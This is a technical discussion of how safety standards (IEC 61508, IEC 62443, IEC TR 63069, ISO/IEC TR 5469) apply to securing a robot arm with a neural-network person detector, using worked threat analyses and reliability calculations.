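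Complete separation of safety and security is harder to defend. In a 2019 mailing-list post on *IEC TR 63069*, a technical report on combining the two, Ladkin replied that separation is useful only up to a point, since safety, security and availability are all characteristics of the whole system. Braband's own framework is consistent with this, because it includes safety-related security requirements in the safety case.

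Problems arise when each team relies on the other without checking. The safety team may assume that nobody can alter the arm's weights, while the security team assumes that the arm will stop safely whatever happens to the weights. Each analysis could be sound given its assumptions, and the arm could still hit someone. BSI lists both this mutual trust and the belief that a safety sign-off automatically covers security as unreliable assumptions.

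The IET recommends keeping safety and security as separate disciplines that coordinate their work. It observes that in many organisations the only manager the two teams share is too senior to know the technical details. For the robot arm, coordination could start with a shared list of assumptions, each with a named owner and supporting evidence. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a UK professional group, published *Security Informed Safety* (2025) as a framework for a joint safety and security argument because there was little guidance on how to structure one.

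### Why a security level does not correspond to a SIL

IEC 62443 has four security levels, SL 1 to SL 4, and IEC 61508 has four SILs. It would be convenient if a SIL 2 function simply needed SL 2 protection, but the two scales measure different things. A SIL specifies how rarely a function may fail dangerously. A security level specifies the kind of attacker that a system should withstand:

| Security level | Attacker or cause |
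|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or unintended violation |
| SL 2 | Simple means, low resources, generic skills, low motivation |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, skills specific to industrial systems |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated means, extended resources, skills specific to industrial systems, high motivation |

Imagine two identical robot arms, one packing biscuits and the other assembling parts in a weapons factory. They could injure a worker equally badly and equally often, so both need SIL 2. But a foreign state is much more likely to attack the weapons factory, so the arm there may need SL 4, while SL 2 is enough for the arm packing biscuits.

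A security level also has seven values, one for each foundational requirement in IEC 62443, as Braband explains. Each value ranges from 0 (no requirement) to 4, so there are 5⁷ = 78,125 possible combinations, and a SIL does not determine which one is appropriate.

A 2015 draft of one part of IEC 62443 tried to calculate security levels from risk reduction, much as engineers do for SILs. It scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied them to obtain a risk R. It then divided R by 4, which it treated as the tolerable risk without giving a justification. The target level was

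SL = the smaller of 4 and ⌊R/4 − 1/4⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. An attack with likelihood 2 and impact 4 has R = 8 and needs SL 1. An attack with likelihood 3 and impact 3 has R = 9 and needs SL 2.

Braband objects that the scores only put the categories in order, so multiplying them is meaningless. If the impact scores were 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead of 1 to 5, the categories would stay in the same order, but the first attack would have R = 2 × 8 = 16 and the second R = 3 × 4 = 12, which reverses their ranking. The draft, which failed its vote, also gave one number where the standard needs seven, and it based the level on risk reduction, whereas other parts of the series base it on the attacker.

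A German railway guideline from 2015 instead bases the security level (SL) on scores for the attacker's resources and know-how, then lowers it by one if, for example, an attack would require access to the site. Applied to the robot arm, moderate resources and system-specific know-how would give SL 3, or SL 2 if the attacker had to enter the factory. The guideline sets only SL 1 for confidentiality and availability, because they have little effect on railway safety. SL 1 for availability might be too low for an arm that fails to stop in time when its controller is overloaded.

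The scales overlap somewhat at the lowest security level. SL 1 covers unintended violations, and safety engineers already have to consider operator errors and foreseeable misuse. Braband counts 41 technical requirements for SL 1. Railway safety standards directly cover more than half of them, and railway systems usually meet about another quarter through good practice. The rest mainly concern denial of service and traceability. He proposes SL 1 as a minimum for every safety-related railway signalling system, but this does not convert a SIL into a security level.

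BSI recommends the lowest level on either scale that reduces the risk sufficiently. It warns that excessive requirements can restrict how a system operates and raise its cost.

### Why security alone does not make a system safe

According to the argument for security-informed safety, a system must be secure to be safe, but security alone is not enough. Even if nobody could tamper with the robot arm, its brakes could wear out, dirt could cover the lens, or the neural network could fail to detect a kneeling worker. Protecting a system from attackers also does not correct a wrong specification, which was the most common primary cause of the incidents in the Health and Safety Executive's study.

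Security measures can still prevent some accidents that involve no attacker. BSI notes that failures often result from honest mistakes or lack of knowledge. A password on the configuration screen may stop an untrained employee from reducing the arm's stopping distance as effectively as it stops an intruder.

### Where safety and security conflict

A lock that keeps out an attacker can also keep out someone trying to help. The IET gives an example from aviation. Large airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can take over if the other is incapacitated. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines installed reinforced cockpit doors that the people inside could keep locked. In 2015, a suicidal co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit of an Airbus A320 and deliberately crashed the plane. The door, which was meant to protect the passengers, prevented the captain from taking over.

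If a robot arm pins a factory worker, a colleague who can't remember the password for moving the arm could be delayed in freeing them. A manual release next to the arm would avoid this delay, but anyone in the factory could use it.

Stopping is usually the safe response to a fault, which also makes it easy for an attacker to halt a system. Netkachova and Bloomfield point out this weakness in railways and power plants. Sometimes stopping is dangerous. Guidance from the University of York describes an attacker triggering a vehicle's emergency brake in the middle of a road junction. The robot arm is safe when it stops, but if an attacker makes it stop 50 times a day, the staff may be tempted to disable the stop function to get their work done.

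Encryption takes time, and the arm must stop within half a second. If the camera, network and brakes together need 460 milliseconds, encrypting and decrypting the images can add no more than 40. The encryption software can also fail. The IET treats such conflicts as ordinary design trade-offs, although it accepts that some require changes to the wider system. Here, the manufacturer could use faster hardware or begin slowing the arm when people are further away.

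Backup equipment can create a conflict too. If two independent protective devices each fail once in every 100 demands, both fail together only once in 10,000. But an attacker with a password that works on both can disable them together, so the one-in-10,000 figure no longer applies. A second device may also give the attacker another way in. Similarly, test points help engineers notice dangerous states, but BSI warns that they may introduce vulnerabilities.

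The response to an attack can also be dangerous. If security software detects suspicious traffic and disconnects the camera, the arm must stop when it no longer receives images. If it keeps using the last image it received, which showed an empty floor, the security measure has disabled the safety function. Security engineers also want to fix a flaw immediately, while safety engineers first want to make sure that the fix does not introduce a new hazard.

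## What IEC 61508 requires on security

IEC 61508 gives a manufacturer little help in deciding how secure the robot arm must be. Parts 1 to 3 of the 2010 edition mention security in only four places, which *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* reproduces. The verbs in these passages matter because IEC uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| Place in the 2010 edition | Content | Verb |
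|---|---|---|
| Part 1, clause 1.2 m) | Security policies and security services are outside the scope | None |
| Part 1, clause 7.4.2.3 | Determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including malevolent or unauthorised action | Shall |
| Same clause | If such action is reasonably foreseeable, analyse the security threats | Should |
| Part 1, clause 7.5.2.2 | If there are security threats, analyse the vulnerabilities in order to specify security requirements | Should |
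| Part 3, clause D.2.4 m) | Describe in the safety manual any security measures that the developers have taken | Shall |

IEC uses "malevolent action" to mean deliberate harmful interference with a system, so when the arm's engineers list the circumstances in which it could hit someone, they must consider that somebody might replace the weights. The standard only recommends the two analyses they would use to work out how somebody could do this and what to do about it. The requirement to describe security measures in the safety manual is also weak, because a developer who has taken none has nothing to describe.

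Ladkin (2019) points out in *Duty of care and engineering functional-safety standards* that neither clause of Part 1 requires anyone to write security requirements that address the threats they found, or to build a product that meets those requirements. A manufacturer could write "reject unsigned weights" in its specification, sell an arm that accepts them, and still comply with both clauses.

The general duty to reduce risk can leave this gap open. Engineers must deal with every hazard they identify, but altered weights add no new hazard to the list. They threaten the stop function itself, so an analysis that only matches hazards with safety functions can look complete even if it ignores altered weights.

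### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

The first edition of IEC 61508 mentioned faults and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not malevolent action. Misuse in this sense arises from common human behaviour, such as propping open a guard. Ladkin doubts that the term could cover an attack that took a skilled person months to prepare. The 2010 wording was meant to cover malevolent action.

The engineers still have to decide which attacks are reasonably foreseeable. Ladkin's example is Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that attacked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility. Many people would say nobody could reasonably have foreseen it in 2009. Now that it exists, the clause can be read either as requiring a company with a few ordinary centrifuges to consider it, or as letting the company argue that no state would bother to attack them.

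IEC 61508's security requirements can have legal consequences. According to Ladkin, who stresses that he is not a lawyer, the UK Health and Safety Executive has used conformity with the standard since the late 1990s as a guide when deciding whether to take enforcement action after someone is harmed. He argues that a company's duty of care includes acting on the threats it finds, so a manufacturer could comply fully with the standard and still fail to meet its legal duty.

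IEC uses stricter wording in IEC 61511, its standard for the process industries, under which a security risk assessment "shall" take place and the design "shall" provide the necessary resilience against the risks identified. For machines such as the robot arm, IEC's technical specification TS 63074, *Safety of machinery* (2023), covers malicious action against safety-related control systems, such as sending false weights over the network. It excludes deliberate manipulation of hardware, such as rewiring or exchanging components, so it does not cover someone swapping the camera.

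### The third edition

The vote on the final draft of the new Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC had not published it by mid-November, so the 2010 edition remains in force. The new text has 2026 in its title, but the 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027.

The scope section of the final draft limits the binding requirements on malevolent action to the hazard and risk analysis (IEC, 2026). For everything else, it refers readers to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family (information security) for security, and to IEC TR 63069 for coordinating security with safety. The final draft of Part 2, on hardware, uses almost the same wording (IEC, 2026).

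The version that IEC circulated for voting in February 2025 went further, stating that if an assessment identified a reasonably foreseeable cybersecurity risk, it was "essential that measures be taken" in all relevant phases of the safety lifecycle. For the arm, that could have meant measures during specification, training, installation, updates and disposal. The scope statement for the final draft no longer contains the quoted sentence.

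It is hard to tell how much protection has been lost. The removed sentence used "essential", which is neither "shall" nor "should", and another item in the same draft excluded precautions against unauthorised people who might damage functional safety. An assessor would have had trouble enforcing the sentence against that exclusion. But a safety engineer can no longer cite the sentence when asking for a security budget.

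The final text looks like a compromise between two proposals that Ladkin, then a member of the teams revising the standard, described in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (2019). His own proposal would have made it mandatory to do the security analysis, set requirements that address the vulnerabilities, and fulfil those requirements. The other would have removed security from IEC 61508. Ladkin wrote in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (2022) that security was "essentially completely left out" of the 2022 committee draft. The final text includes malevolent action in the hazard analysis again, but its scope does not include the duty to fulfil security requirements.

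### What IEC 62443 adds

IEC 62443 contains much of the detail that IEC 61508 leaves out. It starts by dividing an installation into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the controlled channels between them. The arm's camera, controller and brakes could form one zone and the factory's production network another. The arm might need three conduits, one each for production orders, status reports and new weights.

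Each conduit can have its own restrictions. Status reports only need to leave the safety zone, so they can pass through a data diode. This is a glass fibre with a laser at one end and a receiver at the other, so it physically cannot carry anything back. The weights can't use this diode because they have to enter the zone.

The owner of the installation then sets a target security level, from SL 1 to SL 4, for each zone. Suppliers state the level their components can support. If the arm's zone needs SL 2 for integrity and the camera supports only SL 1, the integrator has to find a camera that supports SL 2 or compensate with another measure, such as a locked enclosure around the camera's cable.

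The detailed requirements for components are in Part 4-2. CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), a draft amendment from the European electrotechnical standards body, lists 14 of them under system integrity. The table shows how six of these apply to the arm.

| Requirement | Use in the robot arm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software and information integrity | Detect unauthorised changes to the weights | Whether the authorised weights were any good |
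| Input validation | Reject images with the wrong size or format | A valid image that misleads the network |
| Deterministic output | Stop the arm if normal operation fails | An attack that looks like normal operation |
| Support for updates | Install new weights and software | Whether the new weights detect people as well as the old ones |
| Physical tamper resistance and detection | Seal the controller and record any opening | Anything in front of the camera |
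| Integrity of the boot process | Check the software before it starts | Changes to the working memory afterwards |

Input validation shows the difference from conventional software most clearly. Ladkin estimates that about 90 per cent of published vulnerabilities in industrial control systems result from a lack of strong data typing on inputs, which lets the program accept data of a kind it was never meant to handle. A strict check on size and format would stop many such attacks on the arm's inference software. But a photograph of a worker in a shirt that misleads the model has the right size and format and plausible brightness values, so no rule about data types would reject it.

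Part 4-1 of IEC 62443 covers the supplier's development process. A supplier that follows it produces evidence an evaluator can inspect, such as threat models, security requirements and test results. The process can also be useful for a learned component if the threat model includes the people who collect and annotate the images, rather than starting only with the finished weights file.

### How IEC TR 63069 coordinates the two disciplines

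IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC, 2019), is a guide to using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. As a technical report, it makes recommendations but sets no requirements. It has three guiding principles, which Hunter (2019) explains with examples from railway signalling in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*. Hunter belonged to the working group that produced the report but was giving his own views.

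The first principle is that security measures should protect the safety functions, and that engineers should evaluate the safety functions assuming these measures are effective. The second is that safety functions should not undermine security. An emergency password, for example, might also let an attacker in. The third is that security measures should be compatible with safety functions, since they can block them. Hunter mentions expired certificates, which could lock staff out of a signalling system during an emergency.

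The assumption in the first principle is the controversial part, and Hunter defends it by pointing to the alternative. Engineers who can't establish a probability of failure for an element normally have to assume that it will fail. Applied to the arm's security, this rule would require them to assume that an attacker defeats the stop function, which would make the rest of the safety calculation pointless.

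But the resulting figure then applies only to arms whose security works. Suppose that such arms have 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, comfortably within the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶. Suppose also that security is ineffective in one arm in a hundred, and that an attacker disables the stop function of each of these arms once a year, or about 1.14 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. The average over all the arms is

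0.99 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 1.14 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

which is over the limit. Both attack figures are invented, so the example only shows that a small proportion of wrong assumptions can outweigh everything in the original calculation.

IEC TR 63069 calls the protected setting a "security environment", in which all relevant countermeasures are "in place and effective". Ladkin objects, in a post on *IEC TR 63069*, that nothing in the guide prompts anyone to check whether the underlying threat assessment is complete. In the discussion of *IEC TR 63069*, Martyn Thomas compared the definition to defining a "magic money tree" and wrote that it does not help anyone build such an environment or prove that one exists.

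Hunter concedes that the working group could have phrased the assumption better. He reads it as meaning that security specialists must convince the safety engineers that the countermeasures are adequate before the safety engineers can rely on them. This is a sensible procedure, but the sentence in the guide doesn't make it explicit.

### A joint analysis for the robot arm

The two disciplines can share more work than this debate suggests. Safety engineers draw fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to its causes, and security engineers draw attack trees. In his reply to Hunter, also titled *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures* (2019), Ladkin calls the two essentially the same technique, as long as no one assigns probabilities to the fault tree. One tree for the arm can therefore include both accidents and attacks.

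The hazard at the top of the tree is that the arm keeps moving when a person is within two metres. This can happen because the camera delivers no usable image, the network fails to detect the person, its output arrives too late, or the brakes do not respond. Accidental causes include a dirty lens, an overloaded processor and worn brake pads.

A note to clause 7.4.2.3 adds the question of whether the safety function could itself create a hazard. If an attacker makes the arm stop abruptly while it is carrying a heavy part, the part may fly out of the gripper. The team can address this by requiring the gripper to hold its load during the hardest possible stop, including after a loss of power.

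The team next asks who might deliberately cause any of these failures. IEC TR 63069 distinguishes attacks by insiders, who misuse their legitimate access, from those by outsiders. In a biscuit factory, three attackers seem reasonably foreseeable: a worker who is tired of the arm stopping, a criminal group that breaks into the maintenance company's computers to extort money, and a dishonest employee of the firm that annotates the training images. The team might leave out a hostile state, but it should record why, because the arm could later be sold to a weapons factory.

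**Entry points and vulnerabilities.** Each attacker has a different way in.

| Entry point | Attacker | Vulnerability | Derived requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view | Worker who wants fewer stops | Certain printed patterns make the network overlook a person | A separate sensor stops the arm whatever the network reports |
| Model update | Criminal group with access to a maintenance laptop | The controller accepts any signed weights, including old ones | The controller refuses older versions and loads weights only when the arm is at rest |
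| Training supplier | Dishonest annotator | Nobody can tell from the weights what the annotator taught the network | The supplier records who annotated each image, and the manufacturer has a sample annotated again elsewhere |

The worker's case is closer to misuse than to sabotage. He might find that the arm does not respond to him when he wears a particular patterned apron, and keep wearing it without meaning to hurt anyone. If this is reasonably foreseeable, clause 7.4.2.3 requires the team to consider it, whether they call it misuse or unauthorised action.

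The requirement for a separate sensor needs numbers. Suppose a laser scanner scans the floor and detects anything in its path, but cannot distinguish a person from a trolley. If it stopped the arm for everything within two metres, the factory would lose the benefit of the neural network. The team could instead set it to stop the arm for anything within 1.2 metres of the arm's reach. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres during the half second the arm needs to stop, which leaves a margin of 0.4 metres. The scanner then acts as a supervision function, a separate function that takes over when the learned component behaves unsafely.

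*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* describes a 1992 case from the nuclear industry, recorded by the policy institute Chatham House. A contractor was maintaining a plant's control system remotely, and malware on his computer entered the system through a virtual private network, an encrypted connection. The measures that secured the connection also helped the malware get in. A signed model update can have the same weakness, because the signature protects whatever the developer signed, including any malware.

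A less obvious risk is that an attacker reinstalls an old version with a known fault. Suppose version 3 of the weights often missed kneeling people and version 4 corrected this. Version 3 still has a valid signature, so an attacker can reinstall it without the secret key. The controller can prevent this by storing the number of the newest version it has installed and refusing anything lower. Engineers may still need to go back to an older version if a new one turns out to be faulty, so the team should also specify who can authorise that and how.

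Checking a sample of the training supplier's work gives limited assurance. If the annotator has left people unmarked in 1 per cent of the images and the manufacturer checks 300 at random, the probability of seeing at least one bad image is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If only 1 image in 10,000 is bad, the probability falls to about 3 per cent. The laser scanner helps too, because it doesn't depend on what the network learned.

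**Checking the new requirements.** Each derived requirement can create new problems, so the team has to go through the tree again. Someone could reduce the 1.2 metres to zero on the scanner's configuration screen, so that screen needs its own protection. If the controller refuses weights with an expired certificate, every arm in the factory could stop on the same night. The controller could instead keep running the weights it has already verified and warn the staff a month before the certificate expires.

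The list will also change after the arm is sold. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021), a survey that applies the same clauses of IEC 61508 to robots, notes that security flaws lead to safety requirements that are specific to the robot and influenced by security research. If a researcher publishes a new misleading pattern, the team may have to revisit the row for the camera view even though the arm itself has not changed.

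### What a conventional analysis would miss

Safety engineers often examine a design signal by signal, asking what happens if each one is missing, late or wrong. For the camera, they would consider a broken cable, a delayed or frozen image, and a dirty lens. An engineer who looks only for faulty signals would miss the most difficult case for a neural network, in which the image is accurate and arrives on time but the network's answer is still wrong.

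A conventional threat analysis that begins with a network diagram has a similar gap. The diagram shows ports, cables and computers, but not the floor in front of the camera or the clothes people wear there. It also leaves out the annotation firm, because the firm finished its work before anyone built the arm.

Vulnerabilities in the network are also harder to correct than those in the update software. A programmer can find and correct a faulty check that accepts unsigned files, then test the correction. But if the network fails to detect people wearing a certain apron, there is no faulty line of code to find, and retraining might remove this weakness while introducing another. The most useful requirement in the worked example is therefore the one for a sensor outside the network.

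The conventional analysis is still just as necessary. The worker with the apron mainly endangers himself, but a criminal group that controls the update system could disable every arm the manufacturer has sold. A team that put all its effort into misleading patterns and left a default password on the maintenance laptop would have its priorities wrong.

### Should safety and security have separate standards?

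Supporters of separate standards compare security to electrical safety. A robot arm can give someone an electric shock, but IEC 61508 does not cover that hazard because other standards do. They argue that security specialists should likewise write the security standards, and safety engineers should refer to them.

The argument has some force, and even Ladkin agrees that IEC 61508 is the wrong place for detailed instructions on security analysis. In the thread *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity* (2019), Andrew Banks added that there are already plenty of security standards. He preferred the approach of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which covers the interaction between safety and security but goes no deeper. Thomas replied that this seemed satisfactory for a safety standard, although it left developers and assessors searching for an approved method.

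Security differs from electrical safety because an attack on the weights has its effect through the safety function itself. Good insulation prevents shocks whether or not the neural network works, so a separate team can deal with it. In *Cybersecurity for safety in IEC 61508-3* (2019), Ladkin notes that the software requirements in Part 3, which run to more than 40 pages, take no explicit account of vulnerabilities. An assessor might correctly grade software SC 2, and someone might then exploit a flaw that makes the grade meaningless. He proposed that assessors check whether software can maintain its systematic capability as well as achieve it. One early reader of his 15 pages of amendments considered them pointless and unnecessary.

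Critics also worry that nobody is responsible for resolving conflicts between safety and security requirements. In another post on *IEC TR 63069*, Ladkin asked where any standard says that engineers must compare the two sets of requirements and settle the contradictions. In practice, engineers may be unable to make that comparison. Bishop (2019), in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*, reported from his work at the safety consultancy Adelard that most of the safety and security assessments he saw were separate, and that the safety assessor was sometimes not allowed to see the security recommendations.

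Companies may also assume that someone else is responsible for security. OPC Foundation's *Security policy*, part of a specification for sending safety-related data between machines, sets no security requirements and leaves the threat analysis to whoever builds the final application. Its compliance tests leave out security, on the assumption that the underlying mechanisms are already adequate. This is reasonable for a communication protocol, but the arm's manufacturer might likewise leave the threat analysis to the factory, while the factory's owner might assume that a certified arm had already been through one. The annotation firm is even easier to overlook because it supplies neither a control system nor a component that anyone can plug in.

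*Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) proposes that safety and security engineers work independently but explicitly model how their results affect each other. Its case study links software architecture requirements from IEC 61508 to requirements from Common Criteria, a widely used security standard. For the arm, a link might connect the security claim "nobody can install old weights" to the safety claim "the installed weights passed the tests for kneeling people". If the security claim proves false, the safety engineers know which of their claims to reconsider.

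Separate standards can work if one of them requires somebody to make these connections. IEC 61511 comes close. It requires an assessment and a design that withstands the risks identified, but leaves the technical detail to other documents. IEC 61508 could have included a similar requirement without becoming a security standard. Because it doesn't, the arm's manufacturer can meet its requirements on malevolent action by considering an attack, and any obligation to prevent the attack has to come from elsewhere.

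## Which IEC 61508 software techniques apply to a learned component

Part 3 of IEC 61508 contains tables of software techniques, such as coding standards and test coverage, and the software part of a SIL 2 claim depends largely on these techniques. They work about as well on the robot arm's inference software as on any other program, but few of them give much assurance about the weights, and even fewer would stop an attacker.

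### Technology classes and usage levels

Before choosing techniques, the arm's developers need to know whether existing standards cover their technology. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial Intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) sorts AI technology into three classes for this purpose.

| Technology class | Meaning | Example from the robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| I | Developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards | The inference software |
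| II | Existing standards cover only part of it, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough | The network, if its developers can justify those methods |
| III | Existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows additional methods that would be | The network, if they cannot |

ISO/IEC puts the C++ libraries that run a neural network in class I and considers deep learning models "more likely" to be class II or III. Whether a model is class II or III depends on what its developers can show, not simply on its being a neural network.

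The report also grades how a system uses AI. The examples in this table apply the levels to the arm.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | The network decides whether the arm stops |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A model estimates brake wear for a diagnostic display |
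| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool writes the code that stops the arm |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A planner keeps the arm away from people, so it has to stop less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A separate computer counts finished parts |

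For class I, existing standards are enough at every usage level. For class III, ISO/IEC identifies no adequate methods except at level D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function and its class makes no difference. At every other level, learning has to finish during development, so the scheme would not cover a robot arm that adjusted its own model weights in the factory.

The arm's network is at level A1 and probably in class II. ISO/IEC reaches the same result for a similar machine, a mobile platform that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network estimates distances from the platform's camera images. Conventional software turns the distances into a three-dimensional view, and the platform stops if something is too close. Existing standards cover everything except the network and its output.

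The example is weak evidence that developers can achieve class II. ISO/IEC lists several properties the network needs, but works through only one, verifiability, and only for the network in operation. The criteria include test plans, statistical analysis and a stopping point for testing that the developers choose in advance, but ISO/IEC gives no numbers for any of these. The robustness property covers disturbances from hardware, the environment and ageing. It does not list attackers, although ISO/IEC's parallel example of a car covers small disturbances "malicious or not". An assessor should expect considerably more evidence before accepting the arm's network as class II.

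### The classes in the third edition of IEC 61508

IEC adopted these classes in the draft of Part 1 that it circulated for voting in February 2025. The draft applies to class I software algorithms, applies to class II only in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, and leaves out class III.

A note adds that SILs can apply to hardware running any class of algorithm. A manufacturer could therefore correctly advertise the arm's processor as suitable for SIL 2 even if nobody could justify using the network that runs on it.

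TS 22440 is a three-part technical specification that ISO/IEC has not yet published. Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Part 2 is guidance. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, it will cover in general terms how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, and AI and functional safety experts are writing the series together. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, will contain examples, and voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. In October, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which applies the classes and usage levels to a gas-leak model, still described TS 22440 as a committee draft.

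The arm's manufacturer therefore cannot yet meet the draft's condition for class II. If the third edition is published on schedule and keeps this condition, it may cover networks like the arm's only by referring to an unfinished document.

In the draft of Part 3, IEC instead states that the standard applies to software algorithms of classes I, II and III, and mentions TS 22440 only in a note, for "further details". Read literally, this wording extends the software requirements to class III, for which TR 5469 offers no adequate methods.

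The difference looks more like unfinished drafting than a deliberate extension, since the two parts also give different clause numbers for the class definitions. IEC explains in the foreword to the same draft that Part 3 deals with AI only by referring to outside guidance in its scope. The stricter wording in Part 1 is safer to follow, because Part 3 is only for use with Part 1.

### How to read Annex A of TR 5469

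In Annex A, ISO/IEC TR 5469 interprets each row of the technique tables in IEC 61508-3:2010 for AI. The annex is an example for class I elements and contains no binding requirements. Most rows contain only the statement that the technique is also applicable to AI elements, with no reason given.

Some rows nevertheless cover neural networks, including a suggestion to have several different networks vote on an answer. "Applicable" therefore cannot be taken as approval to rely on a technique for the arm's weights.

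The annex is most useful where it separates elements that depend on the use case from those that do not. For example, ISO/IEC says coding standards can be applied to a general-purpose routine, such as matrix multiplication, but are "very difficult" to apply to the model.

It also mentions a partial remedy for the missing specification. Existing standards for safety sensors break down the detection of people into measurable requirements, such as a value with a stated tolerance from a certain number of pixels. For example, the arm's developers could require that a person two metres away cover at least 5,000 pixels. This requirement would help them choose a camera, but it would not define which 5,000-pixel shapes are people.

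### Eleven techniques on the robot arm

The table below covers ten techniques from Annex A of TR 5469, plus non-interference, which has its own annex in IEC's draft of Part 3. Annex A covers only whether a technique applies to AI, not whether it withstands deliberate interference, so the entries on attackers come from an analysis of the robot arm.

| Technique | Inference software | Weights | Deliberate attacker |
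|---|---|---|---|
| Error-detecting codes | Yes | Yes, for accidental changes to the file | No. The attacker can recalculate a code that has no secret key |
| Diverse monitors | Yes | Yes, by checking the network's answers | Partly. It fails if one attack affects both channels |
| Trusted or verified elements | Yes | Only for the use in which someone tested them | Partly. The evidence covers the version examined, and an attacker may supply another |
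| Coding standards | Yes | No. There is no code to check | Partly. They prevent some flaws that attackers exploit, but not the theft of a password |
| Static analysis | Yes | Barely. It can check the file's format and find impossible values | Partly. It finds some exploitable flaws before sale, but no later changes |
| Structural coverage | Yes | No. Almost any image runs the same code | No. A hidden trigger in the weights adds no new branch |
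| Defensive programming | Yes | Partly, through checks on inputs and outputs | Partly. It rejects malformed images, but not valid ones that mislead the network |
| Formal proof | For some portions | For small networks or narrow properties | Yes, within the proved range, because a proof covers the inputs an attacker would choose. No protection outside it |
| Tool confidence | Yes | Partly. A correct tool can produce bad weights from bad data | No. A good record belongs to the genuine tool, not to a copy someone has altered |
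| Configuration management | Yes | Yes, if it includes the data | Partly. It exposes a substituted file only if the attacker cannot change the records too |
| Non-interference | Yes | Yes, against accidental overwriting by other programs | Partly. It confines an ordinary program, but not someone who controls the operating system |

### Code rules and run-time checks

Suppose the inference software reserves one megabyte of memory for an image, and a faulty camera sends a two-megabyte image. If the software doesn't check the image's size, the second megabyte overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which could be the model's weights. A coding standard can require the check, and a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, can find places where it is missing. Attackers often exploit this kind of flaw, so requiring the check improves both safety and security.

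Worst-case execution time analysis, a form of static analysis that establishes how long a program can take, is easier for a neural network than for many conventional programs. A program with many branches may have a slow path that testers rarely see, but a typical image network performs the same operations on every image. If it needs two billion multiplications and the processor is certain to complete 100 billion a second, every image takes about 20 milliseconds. The developers can compare that with the half second in which the arm must stop.

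Defensive programming means writing software that detects abnormal data and reacts in a predetermined way. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the European standard EN 50716 for railway software, describes checks that values are in range and physically plausible, and that the software itself is complete. ISO/IEC considers the technique appropriate for the software in an AI system but not for its data.

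Plausibility checks can still catch some of the network's mistakes. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves about 5 centimetres between images from a camera that takes 30 a second. If the network detects someone in the middle of the floor and reports an empty floor in the next image, the person cannot have left. The software can treat this as a missed detection and keep the arm at rest. This check does not work if the network has failed to detect the person since they came through the door, which a misleading pattern on a shirt might cause.

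Annex A also suggests checking whether the images have drifted from the training data, for example because the factory has installed new lighting. If they have, the software could slow the arm until somebody has tested the network under the new lighting.

### What a formal proof can cover

A formal proof shows that a program has some property for every input in a stated range. Imagine a toy network that looks at two pixels with brightness x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It reports a person when the score

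s = 2 × max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

is above 0.45. For x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the score is 1.1. If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the difference x₁ − x₂ stays between 0.3 and 0.7, so the first term is at least 0.6. The second term cannot be negative, so the score never falls below 0.6. No change of this size can hide the person, whether it comes from a dusty lens or an attacker.

If each pixel can change by 0.15, the same calculation guarantees a score of only 0.4, and the proof fails. But the network would still detect the person, because the lowest score it can reach is 0.5. The calculation takes the worst case for each term separately, although no pair of pixels produces both worst cases at once.

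In a large network, this kind of slack can build up from layer to layer until the guarantee is useless. More exact methods need much more computation. ISO/IEC concludes that some formal proof is possible but "hardly possible" for a whole AI application because of the size of the code. Even a successful proof about small changes in brightness would not cover a patterned apron, which changes many pixels by a large amount.

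### Monitors, tools and shared processors

A diverse monitor checks a function by different means from those the function uses. In Annex A, ISO/IEC accepts either a conventional mechanism or a second AI model with a different design or training. It also recommends diversity in the training data and hardware.

Suppose two networks each miss one person in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same person in one case in a million. But if a tenth of each network's errors involve crouching workers whom the other also misses, both miss about one person in 10,000. Two networks trained on the same photographs may well share such errors.

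A conventional monitor avoids the shared training, but *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* cautions that such a monitor may not process images reliably. The arm's laser scanner avoids this problem because it measures distances and does not need to recognise anyone.

It is easier to establish confidence in the tools that run a network than in the tools that train it. Training frameworks are usually off-the-shelf products, so ISO/IEC considers it difficult to insist on certified ones, but it describes the compiler TensorRT as certified. Developers can also test the compiler by comparing the network's answers on the same 10,000 images before and after compilation. They can't test training this way because nobody knows in advance what the right weights are.

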